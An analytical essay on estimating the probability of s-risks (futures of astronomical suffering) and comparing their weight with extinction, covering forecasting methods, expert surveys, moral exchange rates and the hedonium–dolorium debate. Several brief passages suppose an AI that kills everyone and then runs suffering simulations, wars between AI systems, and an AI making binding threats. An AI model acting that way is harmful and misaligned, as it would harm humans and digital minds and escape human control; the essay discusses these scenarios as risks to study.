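The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that the total probability of an s-risk is too high to ignore, even if every known route is improbable. It starts from a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for $100 and promises to repay an infinite amount tomorrow. If the promise has any chance of being true, the expected gain is infinite, yet handing over the money seems absurd. One solution is to treat extremely small probabilities as zero. *Non-Negligible* accepts that this may be sensible, but argues that the probability of s-risks is above the cut-off.

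Its main argument is that s-risks are disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes is enough. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, people could still farm animals on a cosmic scale or set up an oppressive regime. Avoiding an s-risk means avoiding it by every route. How much this raises the total depends on how the routes are related. Suppose there are five, each with a 1% chance:

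| Relation between the five routes | Chance that at least one occurs |
|---|---|
| No two can occur together | 5% |
| Independent | 4.9% |
| All need a shared condition with a 10% chance, and each then has a 10% chance | 4.1% |
| All need a shared condition with a 2% chance, and each then has a 50% chance | 1.9% |
| All occur together or not at all | 1% |

If the five routes are independent, the total probability is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, because avoiding all five means avoiding a 1% chance five times. If they share a condition that has a 10% probability, the total is 0.10 × (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). Both rows with a shared condition assume that the routes are otherwise independent. However the routes are related, the total is at least the probability of the most likely route and at most the sum of all the routes' probabilities.

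Having five routes can therefore multiply the estimate by at most five. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance, the total would be at most five in a billion, which a person who ignores tiny probabilities would probably still ignore. The argument works only if at least one route is fairly likely by itself, or if there are an enormous number of unlikely ones. Describing the routes more finely doesn't help, because dividing "a cruel ruler" into ten kinds of cruel ruler adds nine routes without making a cruel ruler any more likely.

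The known routes are not independent, because they share conditions. Suffering digital workers and conscious simulations both require machines that can have experiences. Conflicts between AI systems, cruel rulers and near misses could harm humans or animals without such machines, but there would be far fewer victims. Farms and wildlife on other planets don't require conscious machines, but they require space settlement, which would also greatly increase the suffering that the other routes could cause. Advancing technology and a growing population, which the article gives as further reasons for concern, are also shared conditions, and they make each route more likely.

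A shared condition may lower the total only slightly. With the 10% condition in the table, the total is 4.1%, just below the figure for independent routes, because each route still faces its own obstacles. The total falls to 1.9% when the shared condition is the main obstacle. Some routes also tend to exclude each other, which raises the total. An AI that kills everyone early on prevents humans from farming animals on other planets, and a ruler whose AI has no rivals won't fight a war against a rival AI.

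Dependence has a bigger effect on the estimate's stability. If the five routes are independent, learning that one is impossible lowers the total only from 4.9% to 3.9%. If they all depend on the 10% condition, learning that it can't be met lowers the total from 4.1% to zero, while learning that it will be met raises the total to 41%. The estimate is then largely a guess about one question, such as whether machines can be conscious.

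A fault tree, which engineers use to analyse accidents, combines both calculations. It links the steps within each route with "and", and links the routes with "or". A Bayesian network can also represent a shared condition, because it records how the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks higher for handling uncertainty, but they warn that when evidence is sparse, the result depends heavily on the probabilities the modeller starts with.

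*Non-Negligible* also argues that s-risks need no new mechanism, since cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before. These precedents support some steps of a route more than others. In the digital-minds example, they are good evidence for the step with a 50% chance, since people have often tolerated suffering that benefited them. But raising that step to 100% would only double the estimate, from 1% to 2%. The less likely steps are that someone will run vast numbers of digital minds and that such minds can suffer, and the history of slavery can't show whether either is true.

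### Slavery, factory farms and other precedents

A reference class is a group of similar cases in which the frequency of an outcome gives a first estimate of its probability in a new case. An insurer who knows only a new driver's age can start from the accident rate for drivers of that age. Slavery, factory farming and mass atrocities are the obvious precedents for s-risks, but the estimate depends on which reference class they are placed in.

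Suppose the reference class is every group that was profitable to exploit and had no political power. Mass suffering looks common in this class, which includes slaves and farm animals. The known cases are probably a biased sample, though, because historians write about the groups that people exploited, and people who could have profited from cruelty but chose not to left much less evidence.

The class could instead be centuries of human history, none of which contained an s-risk. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. The roughly 100 centuries since farming began give a chance of 1 in 102, or about 1%, for the next century. The roughly 3,000 centuries since our species appeared give about 0.03%. Neither figure deserves much weight, because nobody in those centuries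 could have caused an s-risk.

Another approach is to extrapolate from smaller events. Beard and colleagues cite work that assumes deaths from biological attacks follow a power law. If atrocities also follow one, the number with at least *x* victims is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>, where a higher α means that atrocities become rarer more quickly as they get larger. Suppose, for illustration, that ten atrocities per century have at least a million victims. One with 10<sup>14</sup> victims would be a hundred million times larger than one with a million. With α = 0.5, atrocities at least that large would be 10,000 times rarer, which gives about a 0.1% chance per century. With α = 1, they would be a hundred million times rarer, and the chance would be one in ten million.

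The extrapolation also goes far beyond the number of people alive today. No atrocity can have 10<sup>14</sup> human victims until somebody can create that many people, and past atrocities are no evidence of whether or when that will happen. If it does, the old pattern may no longer apply. Beard and colleagues make a similar point about pandemics, where crowded cities, air travel and factory farming have changed conditions since earlier outbreaks.

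Near misses are sometimes more useful than disasters for estimating a risk. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is about a two-in-three chance that none will hit in a century. Someone who counted only strikes would then underestimate the danger, but records of asteroids that narrowly missed could correct the estimate. For s-risks, the nearest equivalent is perhaps the reversed training run at OpenAI, where an AI learned the opposite of what researchers intended. Counting such incidents might show how often this kind of error happens, but not how often one would go unnoticed in a system too powerful to correct.

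### Asking experts

Beard and colleagues think researchers should use structured discussion among experts more. In a Delphi study, an organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them between rounds, and people whose answers are far from the rest must justify them. This lets people learn from each other without having to defend an earlier answer in public.

Good questioning can help experts judge events they have never considered. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they tended to deny that it could happen. He pointed to other natural disasters on that scale and asked what would make one impossible in their field. Then he asked what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one still called it impossible, and that expert now had a specific reason, a belief that public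 health measures would always stop it. The same approach might work for s-risks, because many AI researchers have probably never thought in detail about how one could happen.

The choice of experts would matter even more than how they were questioned. Hardly anyone works on s-risks, and most of those who do chose the subject because they already considered it important. AI researchers may not know whether digital minds can suffer, philosophers of mind may not know how AI systems work, and neither group specialises in how states treat the powerless. A panel could include experts from all these fields, but it would then need a way to combine their answers.

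Combining experts' answers can produce inconsistent results even if each expert is consistent. Suppose three experts estimate the probability of each step in a two-step route. One says 10% and 90%, another says 90% and 10%, and the third says 20% and 20%. Their estimates for the whole route are 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median is 9%. But the median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%, so an organiser could honestly report either 9% or 4%.

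Conditional probabilities are hard to judge. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which doctors had to estimate many of them for oesophageal cancer. When the doctors marked several estimates on one line from 0 to 1, they seemed to space the marks to look attractive. They were also asked to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, which they found very difficult or impossible because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. A similar question about s-risks might require experts to picture a hundred civilisations that run on digital minds, although no such civilisation has been observed.

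### Tournaments and markets

Forecasting tournaments, which reward accuracy instead of expertise, have identified "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events, usually a year or two ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute invited both superforecasters and specialists to its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 169 people took part in a four-stage process that rewarded them for persuading each other as well as for accurate predictions.

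The median specialist gave human extinction a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. Months of debate changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Participants who worried most about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits this explanation. People would be at least as tempted to do this with s-risks, many of which are further in the future.

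The Institute then tried a smaller and more intensive debate about AI. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the results in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The 22 participants were in two groups, one that put the risk by 2100 at 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. They each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and by the end most could explain the other side's arguments. They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their views closer together. The best one they found would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

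The two groups disagreed much less about a longer period. When asked about the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Besides extinction, the set included a halving of the human population together with a large fall in well-being, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for 2100. Still, much of the dispute seems to have been about timing. A tournament on s-risks might similarly find that forecasters who give an s-risk almost no chance this century think it quite likely over the next ten thousand years.

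In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 5 cents, the price suggests a probability of about 5%. This method fails for human extinction because nobody could collect the winnings. The forecasting site Metaculus has an extinction question but can only ask people to answer it in good faith. Beard and colleagues report that even for ordinary events, prices become biased when the outcome is far in the future.

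They suggest using markets for events that make a catastrophe easier to understand without causing it, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon. For s-risks, traders could bet on whether a major country will give digital minds legal protection by 2040, or whether any company will let an AI make binding threats. Somebody would still have to judge how much the answers should change an s-risk estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find better short-term questions about AI risk with "conditional trees", which link earlier events to later outcomes they might make more or less likely.

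### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters normally learn from finding out that they were wrong. They can't do this with a question about whether an s-risk will ever occur, because the answer will never be a definite no. A deadline would allow one, but a deadline of 2100 would exclude most s-risks, and the year 10000 would be too late to score any forecaster alive today.

Checking a forecast also requires someone who can report the outcome accurately. If an AI kills everyone and then runs simulations full of suffering, no forecaster will be alive to see the result. A cruel regime that took over would be unlikely to let anyone report honestly on its victims. In a society that is comfortable with the suffering it causes, people may examine the question carefully and still reach the wrong answer.

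Organisers have tried to score forecasts without waiting to see whether the event happens. In the 2022 tournament, participants also predicted what the others would say, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction than the rest. Another proposal is to ask people today what probability a panel will give in five years, and to repeat this every five years. Both methods give feedback soon enough to be useful, but they score people on how well they predict opinions, so they don't penalise an error that nearly everyone shares.

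Even a complete record of everything that happened would not settle whether digital minds suffered, because there is no agreed theory of consciousness. In the digital-minds example, someone who gives the minds a 1% chance of being able to suffer puts the whole route at 0.05%, while someone who gives them a 90% chance puts it at 4.5%. The two could agree about every event that could be recorded and still differ by a factor of 90.

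Researchers can at least find out what people believe about this step. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is a survey that asked AI researchers and the public for forecasts about AI with subjective experience. Some respondents had to give the probability that an event would happen by a given year. Their answers could replace the invented 20% in the example, if adjusted for the difference between having experiences and being able to suffer. But they measure opinion, which could change a lot without any new evidence about machines.

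### Very small numbers

Many people think s-risks are very unlikely, and people are bad at stating very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute found this when it asked several hundred members of the public how likely extinction was by 2100. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, roughly between those of the superforecasters and the specialists. The institute then asked the same people again, this time giving them examples of low probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asking them to answer in the form "1 in X".

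| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The answers fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. The follow-up both added examples and replaced percentages with odds, so it isn't clear how much of the drop each change caused. Karger said that when later tests left out the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have been badly miscalibrated, or they may have meant only that extinction was extremely unlikely and used whatever number seemed to express that.

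*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20", although the two are equal. Someone who thinks a danger is remote might therefore be satisfied with 1% but find 1 in 100 alarming, and choose a much larger X when asked for an estimate in the form "1 in X". The paper recommends giving the same figure in several formats.

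Results can vary widely even when the wording stays the same. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys, each of more than 200 people, that asked the same question about extinction. The median was 1% in one and 100,000 times lower, at 0.00001%, in the other. In a third survey, the lowest option was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so people who considered extinction virtually impossible would have had to choose it.

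This can affect experts too. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI causing extinction. Asked whether she thought the chance was zero, she said no, maybe 15%. The effect may be smaller for the Institute's tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities than the public. But at the time of Karger's own interview, nobody had repeated the odds experiment with superforecasters or specialists.

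Asking people about an unlikely event can also change how likely they think it is. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) explains that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but exaggerate them once asked to consider the possibility. Estimates of s-risks are probably subject to both errors. A person who has never heard of s-risks gives them no probability, while someone who has just watched Greta suffer in *Black Mirror* may find them too easy to imagine. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to happen exactly as told.

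Researchers can study these errors by asking about events with known frequencies. Karger suggested asking people how likely an American is to die from a bee sting or a lightning strike, with different wordings for different groups, and checking the answers against official statistics. Surveys about catastrophes could then use the wording that produced the most accurate answers. This would reduce the errors that come from how people use numbers, but it wouldn't help them decide what to believe about conscious machines.

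### Is a precise number justified?

Some philosophers think that weak evidence justifies only an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For example, a person might believe that the chance of an s-risk is between 0.125% and 8% but have no best estimate within that range. In a thought experiment that supports this view, a person chooses between winning a prize if an s-risk occurs and entering a lottery for the same prize. If her credence in an s-risk were exactly 1%, she would reject a lottery with a 0.99% chance of winning but choose one with a 1.01% chance. Hardly anyone has preferences that precise. Many people would remain undecided even if the lottery's chance doubled, which suggests that they have no exact credence.

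A forecaster can also leave part of the probability uncommitted. Beard and colleagues describe a technique in which the forecaster judges separately how far each piece of evidence supports an outcome and how far it counts against it. For example, human adaptability might give 30% support to surviving the next 1,000 years and 10% to not surviving. The remaining 60% stays uncommitted because the evidence doesn't justify assigning it to either outcome. Most of the evidence about s-risks would probably leave an even larger share uncommitted.

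Weather forecasters face a milder version of the problem. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) argues that a probability from an imperfect model can mislead people about how uncertain the forecast is, and recommends that forecasters offer odds as if they were taking bets. A cautious bookmaker who knows little about a horse leaves a gap between the prices for betting on it and betting against it, and the gap widens as the bookmaker's ignorance increases. For s-risks, the gap might run from 0.1% to 10%.

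A more radical position is that nobody should estimate the probability at all. The Center for Reducing Suffering comes close to this when it admits that nobody can calculate the precise probability of an s-risk. But it also concludes that the probability is too high to neglect, which means it lies above some threshold. To defend that conclusion against someone who puts the probability at one in a trillion, the Center would need to say roughly where the threshold is and why the probability exceeds it.

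The usual reply to people who refuse to give a number is that their decisions imply one anyway. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a disaster that would otherwise cost $100 million. On expected cost, the precaution is worth buying if the disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening. Anyone who decides against it is acting as if the chance were lower. Karger similarly argues that politicians rely on unstated forecasts whenever they discuss whether a risk is serious enough to regulate. If they state a figure, other people can at least challenge it.

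*Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) adds that verbal ratings such as "high" or "low" often mix facts with preferences. One official may call a risk low because it is improbable, and another because he doesn't much mind the consequences. Such ratings also make it hard to compare risks or to account for how one risk depends on another. For s-risks, a verbal rating could hide the disagreement about conscious machines that a calculation would expose.

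The reply is limited, however, because refusing the $1 million precaution shows only that a person treats the probability as below 1%, which could mean 0.9% or one in a billion. Many decisions don't require a more exact estimate. If the range is 0.125% to 8%, a precaution that is worthwhile at any probability above 0.01% is clearly a good idea, and one that is worthwhile only above 20% clearly isn't. The range isn't enough to decide when the threshold falls inside it.

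At that point a person needs a rule for choosing, and the usual rules give different answers. The ordinary midpoint of the range is about 4%. The midpoint by ratio, which is eight times the bottom and one eighth of the top, is 1%. Averaging over the range, with every doubling treated as equally likely, gives about 1.9%. Someone using the ordinary midpoint would therefore take a precaution that is worthwhile only above 3%, but someone with the same beliefs about s-risks who used either of the other rules would not.

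## How likely must s-risks be to matter as much as extinction?

How likely an s-risk must be to justify a precaution depends on how bad it would be and how much the precaution would help. If an s-risk were a hundred times as bad as extinction and equally hard to prevent, it would matter as much as extinction even if it were a hundred times less likely. Most of the disagreement is about how much worse an s-risk would be, and whether anyone can put a number on it.

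### The break-even calculation

Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0, and a future with an s-risk −*k*. A person can find her own *k* by asking at what odds she would choose a gamble between the good future and the s-risk over certain extinction. If she would accept any odds better than even, her *k* is 1. If she would insist on at least 100 chances of the good future for every chance of the s-risk, her *k* is 100.

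Suppose extinction has a 10% chance, an s-risk 0.1%, and a good future 89.9%. Eliminating extinction risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a good future, which is worth 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. The value of eliminating the s-risk depends on what replaces it. If humanity dies out instead, the gain is 0.001 × *k*, which equals 0.10 when *k* is 100. If humanity gets the good future instead, the gain is 0.001 × (*k* + 1), so *k* only has to be 99.

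Averting an s-risk could leave either an empty world or a thriving one. In his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel imagined a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, but it would end any suffering the AI was causing, and might leave an empty world. Preventing a war between AI systems might leave a thriving one. Which world is left makes little difference when *k* is near 100. When *k* is 1, an s-risk must have a 10% probability to matter as much as extinction if humanity would otherwise die out, but only 5% if it would otherwise flourish.

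Nobody can remove a whole risk, so the calculation also has to include how much of each risk a given effort removes. Suppose a sum of money could eliminate 1% of the extinction risk but only 0.1% of the s-risk. Spending it on extinction gains 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. Spending it on s-risks gains 0.001 × 0.001 × *k* = 0.000001 × *k*. The two are now equal when *k* is 1,000. In general, the break-even *k* is how many times more likely extinction is than an s-risk, multiplied by how many times more effective extinction work is than s-risk work.

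The same formula gives the probability an s-risk must have to matter as much as extinction for each value of *k*. The table assumes that the chance of extinction is 10% and that humanity would die out if the s-risk did not occur.

| *k* | Probability needed if both kinds of work are equally effective | Probability needed if s-risk work is ten times less effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Impossible (100%, when extinction already has 10%) |
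| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |

These figures rest on several assumptions. All good futures are equally good, and all s-risks are equally bad, although in reality some s-risks would be vastly worse than others. Only futures that are bad on balance count as s-risks, so a flourishing galaxy where a tiny share of minds suffer doesn't count unless that suffering outweighs everything else. If an AI kills everyone and then runs simulations that contain suffering, that counts as an s-risk and not as extinction, so that no future is counted twice. Extinction has a value of exactly 0, though a world without people might still contain suffering animals or contented machines.

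The calculation also assumes that a world saved from extinction goes well. If such a world faces the same odds of an s-risk as any other, saving it is worth less, and the break-even *k* falls from 100 to about 90, or from 1,000 to about 470. Finally, the calculation multiplies value by probability however small the probability is, which many people refuse to do.

### "A million times worse"

The figure of 1,000 comes from the LessWrong discussion of Daniel's talk. The reader who thought s-risks might be over a million times worse than an existential catastrophe, but not a million times less likely, concluded that focusing on them was right and asked why everyone shouldn't.

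Another reader, who thought s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction, replied that the available ways of preventing them were also perhaps 10 times less effective, for a combined factor of 1,000. The reader rejected the ratio of a million to one, but agreed that anyone who really believed it should be concerned mainly with s-risks, since a million is far more than 1,000.

It gave three reasons. Future minds might be able to feel joy as efficiently as pain, in which case the best future would be about as good as the worst would be bad. Human intuitions about suffering are doubtful evidence because they are products of evolution. And the million seemed to come from averaging ratios, which is a mistake when a person is unsure which ratio is right. These points drew partly on earlier posts by Carl Shulman and Brian Tomasik.

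The first reader wasn't persuaded about joy, because people value more than pleasure. They also value friendship, knowledge and achievements in the outside world, all of which seem harder to produce than pain, which only requires a mind in the right state. Someone else added that a good life needs many things to go right together, and one failure can ruin it. A third participant objected that this difficulty doesn't lower the maximum value that could be achieved. If the extra ingredients are complicated but use little matter or energy, a civilisation that knows how to supply them could still fill the universe with lives as good as the worst lives are bad.

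### Each side wins by choosing the unit

The mistake with ratios is easiest to see in someone who gives a 50% chance to the view that the worst future is a million times as bad as the best future is good, and a 50% chance to the reverse. If she takes the best future as her unit, the worst future is either a million or a millionth as bad as the best is good. That averages about 500,000, so s-risks seem overwhelmingly important. If she takes the worst future as her unit, the best future is worth either a millionth or a million. That also averages about 500,000, but now a good future seems overwhelmingly important, and so does preventing extinction.

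Her beliefs are evenly balanced, but each calculation gives a lopsided answer. When one quantity is the fixed unit, the average gives most of the weight to whichever view makes the other quantity enormous. The puzzle resembles the two-envelopes problem, in which one envelope contains twice as much money as the other and a careless calculation always recommends swapping.

According to the reply, there is probably more than a 25% chance that good experiences can be produced as efficiently as bad ones. Suppose the chance is exactly 25%, and that otherwise the worst future is a million times as bad as the best is good. With the best future as the unit, the expected badness of the worst is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1,000,000, or about 750,000. With the worst future as the unit, the expected value of the best is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.000001, or about 0.25, so the worst is only 4 times as bad as the best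 is good. Since the break-even figure is 1,000, s-risks matter far more than extinction in the first calculation and far less in the second.

If the uncertainty is about facts, a fixed unit can settle the matter. Someone could measure all joy and suffering against an experience she has had, such as stubbing a toe. Suppose she is sure that the worst future would contain 10<sup>30</sup> units of suffering, but unsure whether the best would contain 10<sup>30</sup> units of joy or only 10<sup>24</sup>. Expected suffering is then 4 times expected joy. If she is instead sure that the best future would contain 10<sup>24</sup> units of joy, but unsure whether the worst would contain 10<sup>30</sup> units of suffering or only 10<sup>24</sup>, expected suffering is 750,000 times expected joy. The result therefore depends on whether she is unsure how strong joy could be or how strong pain could be.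 The reply relied on the idea that future minds could feel far more joy than humans do, which fits the factor of 4.

Tomasik argues in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* that no such unit exists if the uncertainty is moral. His example is Jim, who has a fairly painless childhood, develops cancer at 23, and dies after several months of agony. A traditional utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, thinks Jim's life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering, and scores the happiness +10 and the suffering −1. A negative utilitarian, who gives suffering more weight, thinks the suffering was ten times greater than the happiness.

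Someone who finds both views equally plausible might write the negative utilitarian's scores as +10 and −100. The average value of Jim's life is then 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40.5, so it would have been better if he had never lived. But the same ten-to-one judgement can be written as +0.1 and −1, which gives an average of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−0.9) = +4.05. Changing the scale doesn't change either view's own judgements, so the views alone can't settle whether the negative utilitarian cares more than other people about suffering or less about happiness.

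One way to force a comparison between moral views is to score outcomes under each view from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In the example with a 25% chance of equal efficiency, this makes preventing an s-risk 7 times as valuable as preventing extinction, if each would otherwise be certain to happen. Tomasik doubts that the rule works in general. Under it, a person unsure whether to care about all animals or only about herself would probably have to act selfishly, because she can raise her own welfare by a much larger share of its range than she can raise the welfare of all animals.

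He prefers to imagine a parliament where each moral view has seats in proportion to its plausibility and the delegates bargain over resources. If the view with a *k* of a million held 75% of the seats and the view with a *k* of 1 held the rest, the delegates might agree to spend three quarters of the money on reducing s-risks and one quarter on preventing extinction, without converting one view's values into the other's units.

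*The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, which defends a project to compare the welfare of different species, accepts that some, but not all, ways of averaging across views are illegitimate. Even this more permissive position rules out the simplest version of the argument about s-risks, in which a person reaches a *k* of 500,000 just by giving a 50% chance to the possibility that it is a million.

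### What different moral views imply

Classical utilitarians weigh equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally, so for them *k* depends only on how much of each the two futures contain. If the worst future held as much suffering as the best held happiness, *k* would be 1, and with the reply's figures, preventing extinction would be 1,000 times as valuable as preventing s-risks. Most s-risks would probably give a *k* below 1, because their suffering would be a by-product. For example, an economy that devoted a thousandth of its resources to suffering workers, and the rest to machines that feel nothing, would contain far less suffering than the amount of happiness possible in a good future designed for it.

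For anyone else, the exchange rate matters too. Someone who needs 100 units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering has a *k* of 100 if the two futures are equally intense, and a *k* of 0.1 if the s-risk contains a thousandth as much suffering as the good future contains happiness. Preventing the milder s-risk could still be worth slightly more than preventing an equally likely extinction if a good future followed in both cases. The gain would be 1.1 (1 from the happiness and 0.1 from the suffering avoided), compared with 1 for preventing extinction.

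In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus proposed measuring exchange rates by asking people about a new world with 100 humans in extreme suffering and some number of others living in a utopia. Each person would give the smallest number of happy people that would make the world worth creating. Althaus then compares each person's exchange rate with the amount of happiness they expect for each unit of suffering in the future. Someone who expects 1,000 times as much happiness as suffering and has an exchange rate of 100 thinks the future is worth having and has a strong reason to prevent extinction. If her exchange rate were 10,000, she would think the future bad on balance, and reducing s-risks would appeal to her more.

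In their 2016 essay, Althaus and Lukas Gloor reported that some prominent effective altruists privately expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor thought this ratio was far too high, given how much could go wrong, but they still expected more happiness than suffering if extreme forms of each count equally. In the break-even example, a good future is 899 times as likely as an s-risk, so anyone whose *k* is above 899 should expect the future to be worse than no future.

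A person's exchange rate between suffering and happiness may depend on the kind of suffering. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for a single hour of it. Anna's *k* would depend on whether an s-risk involved torture or depression. Other people might rank the two the opposite way. Survey results would also depend on how the survey described the utopia and whether it asked about creating happy people or keeping them alive.

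Public opinion doesn't obviously settle the question either. A reader of *The psychology of population ethics*, a study of ordinary people's views, noted that participants weighed suffering more heavily than happiness. Participants also thought that it is good to create lives that are neither happy nor unhappy, and that adding unhappy lives can improve a world if it raises average happiness. If these judgements are as inconsistent as the reader thought, they are a poor guide to how likely s-risks must be to matter as much as extinction.

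On some views *k* has no upper limit, because no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a conclusion of this kind from principles that many people find plausible. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. Some group of people in agony is worse than any number of people whose lives are only slightly bad.
2. However many happy people there are, adding enough slightly bad lives makes the whole population worse than nobody at all.
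3. Replacing those slightly bad lives with the group in agony makes things worse still, by the first step.
4. So the group in agony, together with any number of happy people, is worse than nobody at all.

Someone could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first step and saying that enough people with slightly bad lives would be worse than a great many being tortured. Or they could reject the second and say that enough happiness can outweigh any number of slightly bad lives. Both claims are hard to accept, but so is the conclusion. If no amount of happiness can compensate for one group in agony, then a galaxy of 10<sup>20</sup> minds that contains such a group is worse than extinction, however well the rest live.

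For people who accept this, the break-even calculation no longer works. A good future can't be worth 1 if it contains any such suffering, and nearly every large future would. Even a perfectly happy future would be worth no more than extinction to someone who sees no value in creating happiness. The only loss from extinction to weigh against s-risks is then the harm to people who already exist.

Many people give s-risks some priority without going this far. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* points out that preventing vast disasters with many badly off victims also matters to people who reason in terms of duties or virtues. These people may have no *k*. For example, someone who believes we have a duty to protect the helpless could support s-risk research without deciding how many happy lives outweigh a tortured one.

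### Could joy be as intense as any pain?

The strongest case for a low *k* is Shulman's (2012) *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, which the reply also cites. He considers a civilisation that can build computers solely to produce experiences. "Hedonium" would produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" as much pain. Using a substantial share of a galaxy's energy for either would produce so much pleasure or pain that the feelings of all humans and animals would be negligible by comparison.

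Shulman expects hedonium to produce pleasure as efficiently as dolorium produces pain, unless somebody finds a reason to think otherwise. Any part of a mind that makes pain worse, such as memory or the ability to reflect, could also make pleasure better. The long-term future would then be good on balance if people made somewhat more hedonium than dolorium. Very few agents would want to fill a galaxy with pain for its own sake, and he thinks even quite weak benevolence could ensure that surplus of hedonium.

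A commenter objected that far more arrangements of matter would kill an organism than keep it healthy, and that horrific pain is easy to cause, while intense pleasure is not. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to damage because nerves can easily detect damage, and that a designer of artificial minds need not copy that link. Another commenter said the amounts of hedonium and dolorium may be connected. If a powerful group wants to create pleasure, its rivals can extort resources from it by threatening to create pain. If nobody with power cares about either, competition for resources will probably leave little room for either.

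Knutsson (2017) doubts that the claim of equal efficiency means anything yet. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, measured in "fearons" and "pridons", which nobody could answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each. Some philosophers define a unit of pleasure or pain as the smallest difference a subject can notice. But a computer that produced as many noticeable differences as possible might seem like cheating, since it could reach an enormous total without suffering especially badly.

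Knutsson also notes that equal efficiency would not make pleasure and pain equally intense. The most efficient hedonium might produce a vast number of mild pleasures, while the worst pain could still be more intense than any pleasure. Shulman's comparison also leaves out the cost of designing and building the computers, which could be lower for pain. That cost matters more for the probability of an s-risk than for *k*. Those who set out to create joy can pay for the research, but if suffering arises by accident, nobody is trying to make it efficient.

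### Evolution as a reason to doubt both intuitions

Most people feel that the worst pain is much worse than the best pleasure is good. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* observes that few of us would accept several minutes of torture in return for as many minutes of any joyful event. Shulman's explanation is that natural selection made injuries hurt more than sex pleases because a deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while a single mating adds only a few. The feeling that pain is stronger would then reflect what was useful for reproduction, and would be weak evidence about the joys that a designed mind might have.

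In the discussion of Daniel's talk, Shulman added that evolution would favor making pleasure hard to reach directly, because an animal that could switch on its own pleasure at will would stop looking for food. Pain needed no similar safeguard, since no animal wants to switch on its own pain. We should therefore expect torture to be relatively easy even if the brain could, with the right changes, support equally intense joy.

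The same kind of explanation can undermine optimism. Animals that wanted to survive whatever their lives were like would leave more descendants. So although people usually want to go on living even if they might face terrible pain later, this is weak evidence that life's pleasures are worth the risk. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* calls this "existence bias", a term it borrows from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. This bias may make people too ready to believe that happiness can outweigh suffering at all.

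The reply under Daniel's talk accepted that evolution explains the wish to live, but argued that the horror of intense suffering has a similar origin. Suffering-focused utilitarians tend to dismiss the wish to live because it evolved, so to be consistent they would have to dismiss both or neither.

The views of people who have felt extreme bliss might help show whether giving more weight to suffering than to happiness is a biological bias or a considered judgement. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites people who have felt such bliss, through meditation or drugs, but only milder pain, and who still think happiness can't match suffering in importance. If limited experience of pleasure caused this asymmetry, these people should have lost it. But they are few, and several already defended suffering-focused ethics. The Center also points out that hardly anyone has felt the worst possible suffering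 either, so fuller experience could move people's judgements in either direction.

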